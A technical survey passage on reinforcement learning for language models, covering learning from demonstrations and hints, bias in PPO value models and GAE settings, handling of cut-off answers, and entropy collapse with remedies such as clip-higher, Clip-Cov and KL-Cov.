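### Bringing in successes from outside

When the model never succeeds, it needs successful examples from another source, usually demonstrations. The GRUE results are good evidence for using them. Prakash and Buvanesh also found that supervised training on a stronger model's successful examples helped with their graph task, but they warn that it biases the later reinforcement learning towards the kinds of solution in the demonstrations.

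A model can write its own demonstrations instead of relying on people or a stronger model. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) shows a model its own failed answer next to the reference answer, asks for a revision, and keeps the revisions that pass the check. A 3-billion-parameter model solved only 0.21% of jigsaw puzzles and 0.03% of clock-reading problems unaided. After one revision, it had usable training examples for 92% of the jigsaw prompts and 57% of the clock prompts. Reinforcement learning with groups of eight answers per prompt taught it neither task. At the unaided success rates, a batch of 32 prompts would contain a group with both correct and incorrect answers about every second step for the jigsaws and every thirteenth for the clocks.

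Trainers can also give the model the first part of a known solution as a hint and let it continue. *POPE* proposes this method, and *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* reports that it raised single-attempt accuracy from 49.6% with GRPO to 53.1% on the AIME 2025 competition, and from 31.0% to 37.8% on HMMT 2025. With 16 attempts, the gains were 1.2 and 3.7 points. The method can't help in fields without known solutions.

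Easier versions of a task need no solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh's 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved their hard graph, which had ten branches of ten nodes. Training with Dr. GRPO left its success rate at zero, as did three methods designed for sparse rewards. Two of these methods give credit to individual steps by testing whether continuations from each step succeed, so they don't help when every continuation fails. Even when a model that could solve the task wrote the continuations, the policy's answers often degenerated into repetition.

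Then they made half the training problems easier and changed nothing else. When the easier graphs had five branches and five nodes, Dr. GRPO also learned the hard task. But with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In these last two cases, it solved the easy half of the training data and none of the hard half.

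The easier task therefore has to require the same skill as the harder one. This is easy to arrange for artificial graphs but much harder for real problems. According to the reading notes on *POPE*, when easy mathematics problems were mixed into a hard set, what the model learned from the easy problems did not transfer to the hard ones. The model may have just kept improving on the problems that already gave it a reward.

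Singh and colleagues use written feedback instead. A second model criticises the policy's first attempt, and the policy tries again. On MATH-500, GRPO reached 36.6%, a fixed critic raised this to 39.6%, and a critic trained to make the policy's second attempt succeed raised it to 46.6%. Some of the improvement over GRPO may come from having a second attempt, but the fixed critic allowed one too, so the last 7 points must come from training the critic. That gain makes feedback worth the extra compute needed to train and run a second model.

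Verma proposes to address the SWE-bench failure by distilling from a stronger model, the teacher. The policy still writes its own rollouts, but training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, so it can learn even from failed attempts. The teacher would occupy four of eight GPUs. It must use the same tokens as the policy and be able to do the task, since otherwise the policy learns its mistakes. Verma has tested the method only on GSM8K, where it gained about one point, which was not statistically significant. The policy could already solve most of those problems, so the test confirmed that the software works but did not show whether distillation can get a stalled policy learning again.

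## Errors in the value model

PPO doesn't need a group with both successes and failures, because it compares each answer with a forecast from the value model. If the forecast for a hard prompt is 0.01 and the one sampled answer earns a reward of 1, that answer gets an advantage of nearly +1. But wrong forecasts produce wrong advantages, and forecasts for long answers are hard to get right.

With a right-or-wrong reward at the last token, the value model should predict, at each earlier token, the probability that the policy will reach the right answer from there. This might be 30% at the start of a problem, 60% after a good idea and 5% after an algebra mistake. For a 5,000-token answer, the value model has to learn 5,000 such predictions from one result.

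### How credit fades over a long answer

Generalised advantage estimation mixes the final reward with the value model's later forecasts. With $\gamma = 1$ and a reward $R$ only at the end, its formula becomes

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}\,V(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda^{n} R \;-\; V(s_t)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens still to come after token $t$. The weights on the forecasts and the reward add up to one. The reward's share, $\lambda^n$, shrinks quickly with distance:

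| $\lambda$ | 10 tokens before the end | 100 tokens before | 1,000 tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | $5 \times 10^{-21}$% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the formula's average lookahead is about 20 tokens. Training therefore makes a token near the start of a long solution more likely if the value model's forecast rises over the next sentence or so, even if the solution turns out to be wrong. This is a problem because the forecasts are not accurate.

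The same mixture usually serves as the training target for the value model. Its early forecasts then learn from its own later forecasts, and hardly at all from the reward. The default of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and add up to a noisy total, according to Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*

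### A value model that starts as a reward model

Yuan and colleagues, at ByteDance, trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They began with two common settings, $\lambda = 0.95$ and a value model copied from a reward model, as in InstructGPT. Accuracy fell from the start of training, and the answers became much shorter. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so it did not favour short answers, and the cause had to be in the advantages. The team plotted the advantages by token position and found that earlier tokens had a larger upward bias.

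The bias arises because the reward model was trained only on finished answers. It tends to give fragments low scores, with shorter fragments scoring lower. When these scores are used as forecasts, they appear to improve steadily as the answer gets longer. If the score rises by 0.001 per token, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ every early token gets an undeserved advantage of about +0.02, while a token ten places from the end gets about +0.008. Yuan and colleagues don't explain why favouring early tokens shortens answers. One likely reason is that many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage, which would leave the later steps of a long argument with negative advantages.

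Their first remedy is to pretrain the value model. A frozen policy generates answers, and the value model learns to predict their final rewards with $\lambda = 1$. The loss drops quickly at first, as the predictions move into the right range, and then slowly, as the value model learns which tokens are promising. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The slow second stage therefore matters, but too much pretraining may cause overfitting.

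The second remedy is to use different values of $\lambda$ for the two networks. The value model trains at $\lambda = 1$, so that its target at every token is the final reward itself, while the policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the results on AIME were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Both remedies, policy $\lambda$ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
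| Both remedies, policy $\lambda$ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Both remedies, policy $\lambda$ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Both remedies, policy $\lambda$ = 1 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for a version without separate values of $\lambda$. That matches the last row, so this version probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, the result shows that a policy $\lambda$ slightly below 1 helps, but it doesn't test the effect of training the value model with $\lambda = 0.95$.

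Their claim that any value model can supply the policy's forecasts without adding bias is also only partly true. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ adds no bias because $V(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the token chosen at step $t$. But when $\lambda < 1$, the advantage estimate also uses later forecasts $V(s_{t+k})$, which do depend on that token, so their errors can bias the gradient.

### Adjusting lambda to the length of the answer

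*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports the missing test. It combined seven changes to PPO and then removed them one at a time. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024. It scored 33 without separate values of $\lambda$ and 11 without pretraining the value model. Without that pretraining, it collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO, whose model had stopped reasoning and just stated an answer. Two separate sets of experiments support both remedies, though all the experiments come from one company and one size of model.

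The new change to the value estimates makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\,\ell}$$

The advantage formula extends $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens ahead on average, so this adjustment makes it cover a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the answer. Yue and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which gives a 400-token answer the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a 10,000-token answer a $\lambda$ of 0.998. Without this adjustment, the score was 45.

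The adjustment doesn't carry the final reward back to the beginning of an answer. The reward's weight at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ whatever the length, or two billionths for $\alpha = 0.05$. The early tokens still depend entirely on the value model's forecasts, but these now come from hundreds of tokens later, when it is often clearer whether an approach is working.

### Forecasts that look better than they are

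Engineers usually judge a value model by its *explained variance*:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target} - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a constant forecast. It is negative when subtracting the forecasts from the rewards makes them vary more. *EVPO* (2026) proves that zero is the exact boundary between a value model that reduces noise and one that adds it. Its method checks the sign at every training step and uses the batch's average reward as the baseline whenever the value model would add noise.

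This check works only if the target is the real reward. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so any sound method should have scored nearly full marks. With $\lambda = 0.99$ for the value model's target, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training stayed unstable. The target included the value model's own forecasts, which are easy to predict even when they are wrong.

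Qi and colleagues traced part of the instability to the value model, which sometimes predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1 even though the reward was always 0 or 1. This could happen because the usual output layer can produce any number. They fixed it by passing the output through an arctangent curve scaled to the reward's range. They also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, because when a policy already solves nearly everything, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise, and the division scales them up to full-sized updates.

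A value model's forecasts can also be right on average for an answer but wrong about its individual steps. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 64 answers to mathematics problems, stopped each at 19 points and had the policy finish it at least 128 times from every point. The true chance of success often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, but the value model's forecasts barely changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

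They explain this by splitting the squared error for a single answer of $T$ tokens into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (V_t - R)^2 = (\bar V - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (V_t-\bar V)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. Suppose the correct forecasts are 0.2 for the first half of an answer and 0.8 for the second. Their error is 0.34 whether the answer succeeds or fails, while a flat forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Across many answers with the same first half, the correct forecasts would have the lower error, because most of those answers would fail. But a value model is almost never trained on the same long beginning twice.

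If the value model's predictions are flat across an answer, PPO loses much of its supposed benefit over GRPO. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so every token in the answer gets the same credit.

Li and colleagues train the value model at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, plus a fourth at 95% for long answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.5%. Their explanation for the improvement is less certain. Training at three random points also removes most of the penalty on variation, but it gave the smaller model 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

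### What happens when cut-off answers are dropped

Many GRPO recipes leave answers that hit the length limit out of the update instead of giving them a fixed penalty, because the reward for an unfinished answer is a poor measure of its reasoning. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) shows that leaving these answers out of the updates to both PPO's policy and its value model changes what the policy is trained to do.

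Let $C$ be the set of answers that finish within the limit and $P(C)$ the probability of finishing on a given prompt. The average reward among finished answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\pi(y)\,R(y)}{P(C)}$$

The policy affects both the numerator and the denominator, so the quotient rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\nabla\pi(y)\,R(y)}{P(C)} - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\,\frac{\nabla P(C)}{P(C)}$$

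Since $P(C)$ is the sum of $\pi(y)$ over finished answers, and $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the two terms combine:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \sum_{y\in C}\frac{\pi(y)}{P(C)}\,\big(R(y) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

A value model trained only on finished answers learns to predict $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the expected reward $R$ given that the answer is finished ($C$). If we ignore PPO's clipping and treat the whole answer as one action, the average policy update then increases the policy's expected reward on the answers it finishes, but gives it no incentive to finish.

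Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its answers with an average reward of 0.5, and another finishes 20% with an average of 0.9. If unfinished answers get zero reward, the first policy averages 0.45 overall and the second 0.18, but training that counts only finished answers favors the second. A policy can even improve its score by letting answers that would have been wrong run past the length limit.

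When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems with graded scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the reward on finished answers rose while the share of cut-off answers approached 100%. Keeping every answer for both networks caused repeated collapses in reward.

Their first fix drops cut-off answers from the policy's update only. The value model then forecasts $\mathbb{E}[R]$ over all answers, and the average update becomes

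$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla\log P(C)$$

The second term encourages finishing whenever finished answers earn more reward than the average answer, but it is weak while most answers finish. If cut-off answers earn no reward, the bracket equals $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$ times the share of answers cut off. In the true gradient of the overall reward, the corresponding factor is $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$. When 10% of answers are cut off, the second term therefore has only a tenth of its correct strength relative to the first.

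On the programming problems, this fix gave the highest reward and the fewest cut-off answers overall, but cut-off answers still rose sharply near step 160. On mathematics, the run performed much like one with no filtering for a while, then collapsed.

### Why variable prompts dominate the value model's training

The remaining instability, according to Zhou and colleagues, comes from prompts whose rewards vary a lot. For one sampled reward $R$, the gradient of the value model's loss at its output layer is $(V - R)\,h$, where $h$ is the vector of features that the layer receives. The average squared size of this gradient splits into two parts:

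$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(V-R)\,h\|^2 = \|h\|^2\Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R)\Big]$$

The first part is the error that training should remove, and the second is noise that remains even when the forecast is perfect. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is 0.25, which is 25 times the 0.01 contributed by a forecast that is wrong by 0.1. The noisy gradients cancel out over many samples but not within one batch, so a prompt with an uncertain reward can outweigh one with a predictable reward and a wrong forecast. As the value model improves, noise makes up a larger share of its gradients. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that prompts with more variable rewards contributed larger gradients, especially later in training.

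Their second fix divides the value model's loss on each prompt by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. This affects only the value model, unlike GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt influences the policy. If the true standard deviation were known, the best forecast would stay the same, because every answer to a prompt would get the same weight.

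In practice, the program estimates the standard deviation from the same answers it trains on. A group with few successes has a small standard deviation, so it gets extra weight. The forecast for a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time would settle at about 7%, given 16 answers per prompt, a reward of 0 or 1 and the suggested minimum of 0.125 for the standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut can introduce bias but report that it works well.

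The third fix splits a batch of 512 answers into four smaller batches, each with its own update. This limits a side effect of *gradient clipping*, which shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set size. If one extreme answer makes a batch's gradient too large, clipping also shrinks the contribution of every other answer in the batch. After the split, an extreme answer affects only the 128 answers in its own batch. But smaller batches average out less noise, so this fix depends on the second one, the division by the standard deviation. Without that division, a run with one large batch dropped and recovered, while a run with four smaller batches collapsed permanently.

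EasyPPO combines all three fixes. The table shows each method's best validation score from one run per task. All runs used 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models. HL-Gauss PPO is a variant whose value model predicts a probability for each of 101 reward ranges.

| Method | Programming (FrontierCS) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Search (Search-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, cut-off answers dropped for the policy only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
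| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without one of its loss terms | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The relative gains over PPO are 14.9%, 2.3% and 9.5%, or 1.5 to 3.7 points. Each result comes from a single run, so the 1.5-point difference on AIME could easily be chance. The PPO baseline trained its value model for 30 steps before updating the policy, and used $\lambda = 1$ throughout. These are versions of the two remedies for value-model bias, which may be why it did not fail as Yuan and colleagues' baseline did.

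Best scores don't reflect EasyPPO's main benefit, avoiding collapse, because they come from before any collapse. On the search task, PPO, VAPO and the version with only the first fix all ended near zero, while EasyPPO kept its gains. Zhou and colleagues repeated the programming task with three runs each for EasyPPO and the first fix alone. Two of the runs with only the first fix collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did. If the two collapses were distributed at random among the six runs, EasyPPO would still avoid both one time in five, so the consistency across tasks is stronger evidence of its stability than the repeated runs.

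Explained variance was again an imperfect guide. For HL-Gauss PPO on the programming task, it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a collapsed policy's rewards are easy to predict.

### Doing without a value model

Dropping the value model, as GRPO does, gets rid of all these errors at once and frees the memory it takes up. A close relative of GRPO's group average, the *leave-one-out* baseline, uses the average of the other answers in the group:

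$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$$

For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −0.33. An answer's own reward doesn't affect its baseline, so the gradient is exactly unbiased, as Lambert notes. Multiplying Dr. GRPO's advantages for the same group, +0.75 and −0.25, by 4/3 gives the same values.

Replacing the value model with a group baseline removes credit for single tokens. It also prevents learning from one answer per prompt, since a group baseline needs at least two. To test how much this second loss matters, Qi and colleagues compared the two methods using the same total number of answers. Their value-model method, with one answer per prompt, matched or beat a group baseline with 16 answers to each of a sixteenth as many prompts, on models with up to 30 billion parameters. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found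 that VAPO scored 5 points higher with 16 answers per prompt than with one. EasyPPO gives up the ability to learn from one answer per prompt, because it needs 16 or 32 to estimate how much the rewards vary.

Whether a value model is worth having depends on the batch size, according to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, who ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measure how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient, as a cosine that is 1 for perfect agreement. For a batch of $B$ answers it is approximately

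$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine for an unlimited batch and $\nu$ measures the noise. A larger batch removes noise, but it can't repair a systematic error in the forecasts, which lowers $c$. For illustration, let GRPO have $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$, and PPO $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 256 answers the cosines are 0.25 for GRPO and 0.36 for PPO. With 16,384 they are 0.90 and 0.78, and the lines cross at about 4,300.

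In training, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO had caught up by 1,024. On longer command-line tasks, where a 4-billion-parameter agent worked for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO versions that relied heavily on the value model's forecasts lost their lead sooner than those that gave more weight to the final reward.

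The value model saved compute only at small compute budgets. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 answers per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 answers, GRPO achieved the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. These tasks had one training run per setting, and the value model could read the hidden tests that graded the agent's work, which many projects can't provide. This access is legitimate because developers discard the value model after training and the policy never sees the tests. But no such tests exist when the reward comes from human preferences, so the comparison may overstate how much a value model would help in that case.

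## Falling and exploding entropy

A policy can lose variety even when its advantages are accurate. Each update makes rewarded tokens more likely, and in most runs the policy already preferred those tokens. Entropy therefore falls, the answers to a prompt become more similar, and fewer groups of answers contain both a success and a failure. Attempts to keep entropy up can raise it too far, leaving a policy that spreads its probability over nonsense.

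### Why rewarded policies narrow

A language model computes its probabilities from one number per token, the *logit*. Raising a token's logit makes the token more likely at the expense of all the others. This lowers entropy if the token was already likely and usually raises it if the token was unlikely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the size of the effect. For a small update at one position in the text, the change in entropy is

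$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\; \Delta z_a\big)$$

where $\Delta z_a$ is the change in token $a$'s logit. The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens are also the ones whose logits rise most. An ordinary policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a \mid s)A(s,a)$, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\; \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

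The derivation treats every logit as a separate parameter, which real networks don't have.

Suppose there are two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If only the likely one earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.9 and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is 0.036, and entropy falls by $0.036\eta$. If only the unlikely one earns the reward, the advantages and the covariance change sign, and entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy keeps rising until the two tokens are equally likely, after which rewarding the same token lowers it.

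Entropy falls from the start in most runs because a pretrained model's preferred answers are right more often than its other answers. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the measured covariance closely followed the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's preferred answers are more often right.

### A law linking performance to entropy

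Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps used up 73% of the total fall in entropy and produced 76% of the improvement. Accuracy $R$ followed entropy $H$ along the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with two fitted coefficients. At zero entropy the formula gives $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. With illustrative values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.65$, accuracy is 32% at an entropy of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 45% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 then has only two points left to gain, however long it continues.

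For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve on one model, which suggests that the coefficients depend on the model and the data. There is less evidence that the curve is exponential. Over the range from 0 to 0.5, a straight line would match the example above to within half a point, and any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will fit some smooth curve.

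*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar relationship for an idealised policy that chooses among whole strategies. The exponent is $H/\kappa$, where $H$ is the entropy of the strategies and $\kappa$ depends on how the starting policy's strategies are distributed near the best one, so Cui and colleagues' law is the case $\kappa = 1$. Token entropy can move in the opposite direction to strategy entropy. In one example, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27, because the policy used fewer approaches but varied its wording within them.

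The ceiling looks less firm in runs that control entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level, grew while entropy stayed low, and shrank once it recovered. Entropy hovered around its starting value, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy would be −1 if lower entropy always meant higher accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured −0.89 on a coding benchmark, but between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks.

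In other comparisons, too, entropy predicts accuracy poorly across methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500. DAPO had the best score at that size, 77.2%, but the overall ranking did not follow entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which training a model to lower its entropy improved its performance.

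Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns. It is most useful for forecasting where a run without entropy control will level off.

### When two answers are equally good

Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn blame the narrowing partly on the baseline in PPO's advantage. Their example in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023) has a model complete "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two start out equally likely. After each sample, the program adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit and sets the value estimate to the latest reward:

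| Word sampled | Value estimate before | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

Each time the policy switches from one word to the other, the value estimate is out of date and "wedding" gains again, so its probability approaches 100%. Turner and Einhorn would prefer a given kind of reward to produce only a limited amount of change.

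In *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, Sourbut objects that the advantage is correctly defined and that the problem is estimating the value with a moving average at a constant learning rate. Sourbut also denies that the oscillation causes the collapse, and a calculation with an accurate value supports this. If "wedding" has probability $p$, the true value is $0.5 + 0.5p$, and the advantages are $+0.5(1-p)$ for "wedding" and $-0.5p$ for "party". Whichever word the policy samples, the log-odds of "wedding" over "party" increase, by $p(1-p)$ on average. The collapse is slower but still happens, because "wedding" gets a higher reward and nothing in the objective rewards variety.

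With equal rewards, a lag in the value estimate matters. If both words earn 1 and the estimate is right, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. But suppose the estimate starts at 0 and closes a tenth of the gap after each sample. The advantages are then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10, and each goes to whichever word the policy samples. A word that gains early is sampled more often, so it receives more of the remaining advantage. If one word received all 10, its probability would be 99.995%. The effect stops once the estimate catches up, so an accurate value model avoids this particular failure.

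Entropy can also fall because training favors one right answer over others that earn the same reward. As long as the policy still gives some wrong answers to a prompt, every right answer has a positive advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives all right answers in a group the same advantage, but the likelier ones appear more often and therefore get more reinforcement. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) considers two answers with equal reward and a third with none. It proves that if the policy follows the average update, whichever rewarded answer starts out more likely eventually takes all the probability. An exact tie would last, but random sampling would soon break it.

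Suppose two right answers start at 30% and 10% probability, and a wrong answer has the other 60%. If the policy follows the exact gradient until it is right 99% of the time, the first answer's share of the probability on right answers rises from 75% to 96%. The result is the same for PPO with a perfect value model and for GRPO with very large groups. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only how fast the policy moves along this path.

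One remedy is to divide each answer's reward by its probability, which cancels the advantage of being sampled more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for GRPO and finds that the trained policy keeps producing new kinds of solution as it takes more samples, while ordinary GRPO soon stops producing them. If training reached the optimum, a KL penalty would keep the two right answers at their original ratio of three to one rather than make them equal. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, the target policy itself typically concentrates on few answers.

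Turner and Einhorn's remedy subtracts a prediction for the chosen word instead of an average over both words. Once the prediction is right, that word's logit stops changing. In the example, "wedding" settles at 62%. A commenter objected that some collapses are desirable, as when a robot earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for injuring a coworker. A robot trained with the new rule from an even start would still choose the injury about once in 24,000 times. When a tiny transformer was trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, PPO quickly settled on the best strategy. The new rule kept a mixture, but the results varied between trials and may have been drifting towards random play. Turner later concluded that human-feedback training contributed less to language models' lack of variety than he and Einhorn had assumed.

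### How the clip holds back unlikely tokens

PPO's clip also favours likely tokens, even though its limits look symmetrical. At the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one batch before the clip removes its gradient. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so for any token above 0.83 the upper limit never applies. Using the classification of probability changes in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), the effects are:

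| Change | Effect on entropy | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|
| A likely token becomes likelier | falls | upper, but often out of reach |
| An unlikely token becomes likelier | rises | upper |
| A likely token becomes less likely | rises | lower |
| An unlikely token becomes less likely | falls | lower |

The upper limit therefore mostly blocks changes that would raise entropy. DAPO raises it from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%, a change known as *clip-higher*. In one batch, the token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, a small difference that compounds over many batches. If every batch pushed the token to its limit, it would reach a probability of 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

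*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. Jin and colleagues got matching results from smaller changes. Raising the upper limit (clip-higher) stopped the collapse and increased entropy during training, whereas loosening the lower limit to 28% caused the worst collapse of the settings they compared. Tightening the lower limit to 12% helped somewhat, because it kept the probabilities of unlikely tokens from falling as far.

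More updates per batch amplify a run's existing entropy trend. They made entropy fall faster with ordinary clipping and rise faster with clip-higher. Training rewards improved, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose by less than one point. Jin and colleagues also found that less varied training prompts generally led to lower entropy.

### Entropy bonuses, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

The oldest remedy for falling entropy is to add an entropy bonus, $\alpha H$, to the objective. Cui and colleagues found the coefficient $\alpha$ very hard to set. The bonus had little effect at 0.0001 and 0.001, and entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 entropy stayed steady, but the model did no better than the baselines. The bonus always pushes the model toward maximum entropy, which is 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and means choosing among all of them uniformly at random, even though nearly all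 are nonsense in any given sentence. A KL penalty also kept entropy steady in their experiments, but it reduced accuracy.

An adjustable entropy bonus is easier to control than a fixed one. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy was depleted after about 175 steps, and with a fixed bonus, entropy fluctuated drastically from around the same point. Test scores levelled off in both runs. With an adaptive method, AEnt, entropy stayed stable and scores kept improving. AEnt scored best on five of six benchmarks.

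Cui and colleagues' own methods act on only a few tokens. Both methods subtract the batch averages from each token's log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two differences. The average of these products is the covariance that drives entropy down. *Clip-Cov* picks 0.02% of the tokens at random from those with a product between 1 and 5, and removes them from the update. *KL-Cov* penalises any change in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest products (the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model).

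A few tokens can have a large effect because the positive and negative products nearly cancel. At the first training step, the average product for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.003. The top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.11, so they contributed 0.006, twice the overall average. Limiting updates on these tokens, one in every 500, can be enough to turn falling entropy into rising entropy.

The top 0.02% of tokens must be unlikely tokens in wrong answers, because their average covariance of 5.65 is too high for likely tokens in right answers. The average log-probability is roughly minus the entropy, so at an entropy of 0.5 even a token with a probability of 1 is only 0.5 above average. In a group of eight answers no advantage exceeds 2.65, so the product of the two is at most about 1.3. Clip-Cov therefore works mainly by not suppressing unlikely tokens any further, while clip-higher lets unlikely tokens in right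 answers become more likely. Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Both accounts can be true if likely tokens in right answers make many small contributions and unlikely tokens in wrong answers make a few very large ones.

Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. The averages below weight the benchmarks equally (those printed in the paper differ by up to 1.3 points):

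| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

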